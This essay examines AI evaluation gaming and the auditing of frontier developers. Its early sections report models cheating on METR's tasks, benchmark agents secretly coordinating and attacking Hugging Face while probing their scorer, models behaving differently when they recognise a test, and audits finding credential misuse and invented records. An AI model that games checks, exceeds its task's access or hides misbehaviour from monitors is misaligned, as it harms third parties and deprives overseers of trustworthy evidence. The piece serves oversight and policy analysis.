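Cheating can also make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

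In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
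|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, and it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the cheating attempts are left out. So 16 hours is beyond the model's horizon by the first method and within it by the other two.

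Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants the work done properly. It could mislead someone who needs to know whether the model is dangerous, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the report and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal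 oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with the agents' tasks. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

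OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work in its offices for six days to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that unintended faults in the benchmark had made impossible. SWE-bench's impossible tasks only lowered scores, but here they gave persistent agents a reason to study the scorer, since there was no honest way to pass.

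METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR infers the motive of the agents it investigated from what they wrote in their messages and reasoning. That is good evidence when hundreds of agents openly discuss a scorer, but it would be weaker if they had reason to hide their aims.

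In the other cases, gaming mostly harmed people who relied on a false result or whom the check was meant to protect. Hugging Face was harmed even though it belonged to neither group. An agent that can act outside its test can do damage while trying to pass, even if nobody ever uses the score.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers first measured evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding information from a user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%.

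Apollo and OpenAI thought that the model's greater awareness of being tested probably explained part of the improvement. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every additional case where it mentioned a test, those cases would account for at most about 2 of the 13 percentage points. But this count misses any case where the model recognised the test without writing it down.

An experimental OpenAI training run focused on capabilities, not safety, produced much higher rates of awareness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this kind of reasoning about how a model is being tested and scored "metagaming". They warn that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

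Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that models are still becoming more aware of being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. At Anthropic, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge decides whether a belief about being tested shaped a concrete choice. By this measure, such a belief shaped a choice in 43% of the test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema objects that the system card doesn't report whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to correct the test results.

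Peralice tested models in one scenario that tempts them to cheat, then added a sentence telling them that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that sentence, the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the same model behaves elsewhere.

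Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied behaved worse in a safety test than in real programming work. This is contrary to the expectation that models that recognise a test will behave better in it, as Volkswagen's diesels did in the laboratory. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the results were compared with similar moments in anonymised records of real work. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 23% of real ones.

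This seems to be because many models misidentified the test's purpose. Some took it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that makes this mistake may treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it. Attempts that identified the real purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that assumed the opposite purpose.

Good guessers might simply be better models, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence identified the test as a benchmark and also said that it measured behaviour. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and all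 six models came from one developer. Still, a safety test can apparently make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

### Whether evaluation feeds straight into the model

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI differs from older cases of gaming because "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". At Volkswagen, engineers had to study the test and write software to game it. According to the paper, a model learns from an evaluation while it is being evaluated, with no human involved.

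This describes reinforcement learning well, because there the scores directly change the model. It is less accurate for most of the evaluations in this section. A model normally stays fixed while a benchmark runs, and a bad score doesn't by itself change how the model behaves afterward. People at the developer read the score and decide whether to train the model further, on what data, and which version to release. Meta, for example, chose to submit 27 versions of Llama 4 to Chatbot Arena.

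Three different processes can produce a misleading score. The first is deliberate optimisation, in which people choose versions or training data to raise the score. This is the oldest kind of gaming, and disclosure rules can limit it because auditors can ask about the choices people made. The second is unintended selection, in which training rewards whatever scores well, including shortcuts and perhaps the habit of reasoning about tests. Asking staff whether they gamed the test won't reveal this, because they can truthfully say they didn't. The third is recognition at test time, in which a model that has finished training detects that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour.

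The Hugging Face incident partly supports Gasser and colleagues. The agents learned about their scorer within days, during the evaluation, without any human telling them to. But they learned by investigating and sharing notes, which leaves records that people can read, as METR did. Calling the adaptation automatic could discourage people from looking for points where they can still intervene.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. They want oversight bodies to check regularly whether a test still measures what it should, and every major evaluation to expire unless someone revalidates it. OpenAI had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which is a good argument for an expiry date.

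### Partial remedies

A private test set keeps the answers out of training data, and OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write specially and do not publish. But a developer can still submit many versions of a model to a private test and publish the best score, and a model can still recognise the test. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as critics of the Fed's secret stress tests complained. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench because they could read them.

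Evidence from inside a model can reveal that it recognises a test, even if it never says so. But at Anthropic a judge has to interpret the readings, and they don't show what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test. Outsiders also need unusual access to check such evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give some of this access to four groups of embedded evaluators, including one that studies models' internals.

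Records of real use are the closest equivalent to the fuel meters in European cars, because they show what happens outside the laboratory. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. In a separate account of long-running agents, it reports that it built tests from real incidents and that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. But only the developer holds most of these records, and they often miss rare dangers. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a sample of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including it. Replaying real conversations in a simulation doesn't fully prevent models from detecting that they are being tested, because the simulated replies from their tools can contain inconsistencies.

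Testing during training can show when an unwanted behavior first appears. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring models during training and use, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which other AI agents search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials and inventing records.

The developer's response to such a finding can greatly affect how many dangerous models pass the test. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous habit and the test catches 16 of them. If the developer discards those 16, four of the remaining 84 models are dangerous, or about 5%. If it instead retrains the 16 until they pass, and half of them keep the habit but learn to pass the test, all 100 models pass and 12 are dangerous. A second test that nobody used in training could catch some of the 12, but only until the developer starts training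 against it too.

METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's crude and visible misbehaviour, because a developer that notices this would probably notice worse. METR also approved of OpenAI's practice of not training on the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a test before release cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

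## Audits of frontier AI developers

An outsider can study a developer's internal systems only if the developer agrees or a law requires it to give access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law requiring yearly audits of frontier AI developers, and California began to regulate the auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed that year to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

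### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely on developers' own declarations and do not require an outside auditor. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million.

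From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and assess their internal controls. According to Mondaq, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but there are no agreed equivalents for frontier models, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

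The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit can be fined $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the published report will probably matter more than the fine.

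Two California laws, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to have an audit. Under AB 1405, from 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited organization in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the state approves after checking its expertise and methods.

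Developers have a legal reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. The law also directs the state to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier reports that met similar requirements. After an analysis of the gaps, these could include SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates. This will save honest companies money, but it could also allow a worthless SOC 2 report to count as evidence in an AI audit.

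An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's article gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for opening the register of auditors. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

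| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor's access | What the public sees | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, on topics the law lists | No auditor required | None required | Safety framework and risk summaries | Fines of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
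| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The developer, on topics the law lists | The developer | Enough to judge compliance and internal controls | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors and IVOs, within state criteria | The developer, if it wants an audit | By agreement | A register of auditors | An auditor can lose its registration |
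| White House Accord | Each company, within broad pledges | The company | By agreement | Depends on the company | No legal penalty |

All four leave the choice of auditor, if there is one, to the auditee.

### A framework the auditee can rewrite

A frontier developer writes the framework that its auditor will check it against, whereas Enron could not change the 3% rule. Suppose the framework promises that the company will stop training any model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself. If a model gains this ability and the company keeps training it, the auditor has to report a deviation, unless the company first changes "will stop" to "will consider stopping". Under the Illinois law, the company must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, so readers can at least see that it weakened the promise.

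Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. According to The Greek Courier (2026), it replaced hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and said it would grade its own progress on them. It also separated its own goals from its recommendations for the industry.

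Anthropic made the change publicly. Its main reason was that a company that pauses alone lets its rivals set the pace, which may leave nobody safer. That is a serious argument, and a promise that a company doesn't expect to keep is also of little use to an auditor. But Anthropic's auditor now has fewer firm commitments to test, and readers would learn less from a report that the company met its goals. Auditors could partly remedy this by reporting compliance with both the framework in force at the start of the year and the current one.

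A developer may also judge whether it has reached its own thresholds. In August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

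The estimate of 1.97 is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic's public wording was defensible but left out the doubt readers most needed to know about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

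### Counting training operations

The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would take about a month to reach the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

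These rules use fixed thresholds, so a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations escapes the definition while giving up almost no capability. California makes this harder by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't escape simply by splitting one long training run into two.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one 2 × 10²⁵. The small model may have learned much of what makes the large one dangerous, but its training is well below the threshold. If one company made both, the law already applies to that company because of the large model. The gap matters more if a rival company trained the small one.

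A fixed threshold also goes out of date even if nobody games it. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2029. The revenue test can also miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a very capable model before it sells anything.

A compute threshold lets a developer tell in advance whether the law will apply to it, and most universities and start-ups don't need a lawyer to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with the technology, but someone has to measure performance, and a developer near the boundary could deliberately do badly on the benchmark. A regulator could keep the compute threshold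 and have the power to add developers below it, much as the SEC's staff regarded 3% as only a minimum.

### METR's place at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of this material would help malicious people or competitors, but that an evaluator can read the material and publish conclusions about it.

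Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026).

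Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation, because Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

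Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for independent evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the August Risk Report's section on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Because evaluators' rights differ so much between tiers, a reader has to check which tier a report came from.

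METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR therefore has no audit fee to lose, unlike Andersen, whose fees made it reluctant to lose Enron as a client. But METR still partly depends on the companies, because it needs continued access to their models to do its work.

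### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had also just sued the company, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

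In the most ambitious audit, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will get relevant code, data and training results, and can query versions of models saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or practical reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it might be unfavourable.

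Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

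Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If it found that a released model deceived users in 1% of tests and an internal one in 10%, the public would read only about the 1%, although the internal model may be more capable. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. This is a safeguard if the committee acts on the report, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did.

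METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run. METR had proposed a broader survey, and the scope of a second assessment is not settled. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi considers Goodfire's project closer to contract work, and objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The Illinois auditor will have to check this from 2028.

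### Talking to staff

Critics of the programme mostly object to its limits on conversations. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

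Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who thinks only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees. She also points out that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

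OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a pilot, and a company with valuable secrets has legitimate reasons to control who discusses them. But a company that wanted to hide a problem could use the same rules to keep assessors away from the people who knew about it. Dyck and colleagues found that employees have been among the most important sources for exposing fraud in ordinary companies.

The limits on conversation looked worse because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks earlier. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR.

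OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that its investigation confirmed the misconduct. The company also said that the misconduct went beyond this sharing and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

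The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

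OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to an auditor. But under either account, remaining employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this fear by putting in writing what staff may tell evaluators without permission. The three asked OpenAI in a letter to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

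All three saw the terms announced in November as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly.

### What METR could not publish

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic describes the study as separate from the embedded evaluations, but it is the best example so far of what an evaluator with deep access can tell the public.

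METR had internal data from Anthropic for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers disagreed with each other on some points.

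METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The missing parts included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which anyone trying to forecast the next year would most want to read.

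Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

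His argument is strong for a recipe but weaker for a number that only shows how fast the company is moving. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month. A high figure might attract investors, but a low one would keep the company further from its own safety thresholds, so it's hard to guess which way its interests would have biased the redactions. METR's right to disclose the redactions is valuable because it at least lets readers know that they can't check most of the evidence.

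### An independence standard and its loopholes

Transluce plans to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The evaluated company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific conflicts, such as evaluation staff also working for the company or a direct competitor.

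In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the checklist has serious gaps. Its question about jobs covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses someone who left the company last month, recently did paid consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually also ask about past interests, and one he cites asks about the previous 48 months.

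Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's study of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still, accurately, "No". The checklist missed the conflict, but readers could learn of it from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman links to. The general duty to disclose conflicts can catch things that the specific questions miss if the evaluator takes it seriously, but a firm trying to look independent would answer the questions and disclose nothing more.

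Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment continue. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a large investment by a competitor would raise questions about any auditor's independence.

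Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure evaluators face to keep their future access. This seems the most important of his criticisms and the hardest to fix with a better form. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back the next year, whether or not they were paid. California's 12-month rule closes part of the gap on recent employment, but no disclosure rule can guarantee that an evaluator will be invited back.

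### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

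The proposal treats the first level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. It recommends that the leading companies aim for the second level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Such a label would help readers distinguish METR's work at Anthropic from SecureBio's work in the lowest tier, both of which are now called "independent". It would also show whether an audit could withstand deception by the developer. METR has acknowledged that the practices it used for an earlier review of Anthropic would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

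A label showing an audit's level can be as misleading as a certificate. A company that passed only the first of four levels would advertise that it had passed a frontier AI audit, and its customers might not know that this level assumes the company is honest. Companies would also tailor their preparation to each level's requirements. If the second level required interviews with ten employees, companies would prepare ten employees for them.

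Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They want every audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions and to expire when any of those assumptions no longer holds. Under that rule, an audit of a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks would expire when the developer retrained the model, even if the report was recent.

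### An auditor of auditors

The same proposal asks policymakers to create a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

METR's redacted report shows why inspecting AI auditors could help. Financial auditors also keep their working papers confidential, but PCAOB inspectors can read them. A similar inspector for AI audits could read everything that Anthropic redacted and report whether METR's conclusions followed from it, without publishing trade secrets.

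The main objection is that such a body needs standards to inspect against. A PCAOB inspector can check whether an auditor confirmed a bank balance, but an inspector of AI audits would have to decide whether an auditor had searched hard enough for deception by a model, and the best researchers still disagree about how much searching is enough. If the body wrote detailed standards early, auditors might spend years following methods that no longer worked. It would also need protection from the kind of politics the PCAOB has faced since 2025.

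Oversight wouldn't remove the auditor's need for the client's business. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They discuss the risks of the auditee-pays model and its alternatives in an appendix, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could get more work if governments adopted its proposals. An auditor would have to disclose this kind of interest under the paper's own rules, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

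### Competing verifiers and insurers

California's IVOs are a limited version of a more ambitious idea, in which the government licenses and supervises several competing private verifiers. The idea is attractive because governments struggle to hire enough AI experts, and competing verifiers could develop new methods faster than a legislature could write them into law. The state could also withdraw a careless verifier's licence.

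The rating agencies and New York's emissions garages suggest how competition among IVOs might go wrong. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of a $1 billion court award, and its lawyers think an IVO's audit would reduce the expected award by a tenth. The audit is then worth $10 million to the developer. If courts give every IVO's audit the same weight, a strict audit is worth no more to the developer than a lenient one and is more likely to turn up something embarrassing. The phrase "not conclusive" allows judges to correct this by asking how thorough the audit was, but they would need expert evidence. The state would also need its own back-checks to find out which IVOs were lenient before an accident revealed it.

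Compulsory insurance is meant to give the assessor a financial reason to be strict. An insurer that misses a danger has to pay, whereas a verifier may lose some reputation. Marine insurers founded RINA for that reason. An insurer could charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it until it improved its security.

Relying on insurers to inspect AI developers works best for losses that are common enough to estimate and small enough to insure. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on inspections, even if they would remove the danger. The insurer also has no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate the probability.

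Insurers have asked regulators in America and elsewhere to let them exclude AI risks from policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. This is more modest than requiring every frontier developer to buy insurance, but it would at least show how insurers price the ordinary risks.

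### Assigned auditors and government testers

Randomly assigning auditors has the best experimental support of any reform, because it was part of the package that greatly reduced false reports in Gujarat. If a public body chose each frontier developer's auditor and paid it from a levy, the auditor would no longer risk losing its next contract by writing a harsh report. The body could also assign a second auditor to repeat part of the work. The levy would have a precedent in Illinois, which already lets its agency charge large developers a fee for the costs of running its law.

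Gujarat had many firms that could measure dust from a chimney, but far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model. They are also not interchangeable, since SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Goodfire in models' internals. If five groups could do a job and two had ties to the developer, the lottery would choose among only three, and the developer could easily prepare for all of them. Developers would also object to opening their systems to an assessor they had not vetted. A public body could vet the assessors instead, but it would need enough expertise to tell a real security concern from an excuse.

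Governments could do the tests instead. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, largely by agreement with developers. A government tester doesn't need the developer's fees, and it can use secret information about weapons that no private auditor should have. Officials also carried out the successful inspections in California and Indonesia.

A government tester without legal powers needs the developer's permission, as METR does. A government that sees AI as a race with a rival country may not welcome a finding that its leading company should stop. Governments also have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Direct government testing seems most useful for dangers such as bioweapons, where the government has knowledge that others lack, and for rechecking the work of private auditors.

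### How far the comparison with finance holds

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The two look similar from day to day, since both give outsiders desks, passes and access to internal records. But Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its examiner, limit the examiner's questions by contract and end the arrangement, though with some damage to its reputation.

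The comparison with company audits has other problems. Accountants work with settled rules, such as the 3% test that Chewco failed, but no rulebook could determine which of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol was right. Accountants mainly examine past events, while an AI auditor has to judge what a model might do in untested circumstances.

When Andersen collapsed, its clients could move to one of many other auditors. By contrast, METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's highest tier and is also working at OpenAI. If it closed or fell out with both companies, much of the present system of embedded evaluation would disappear.

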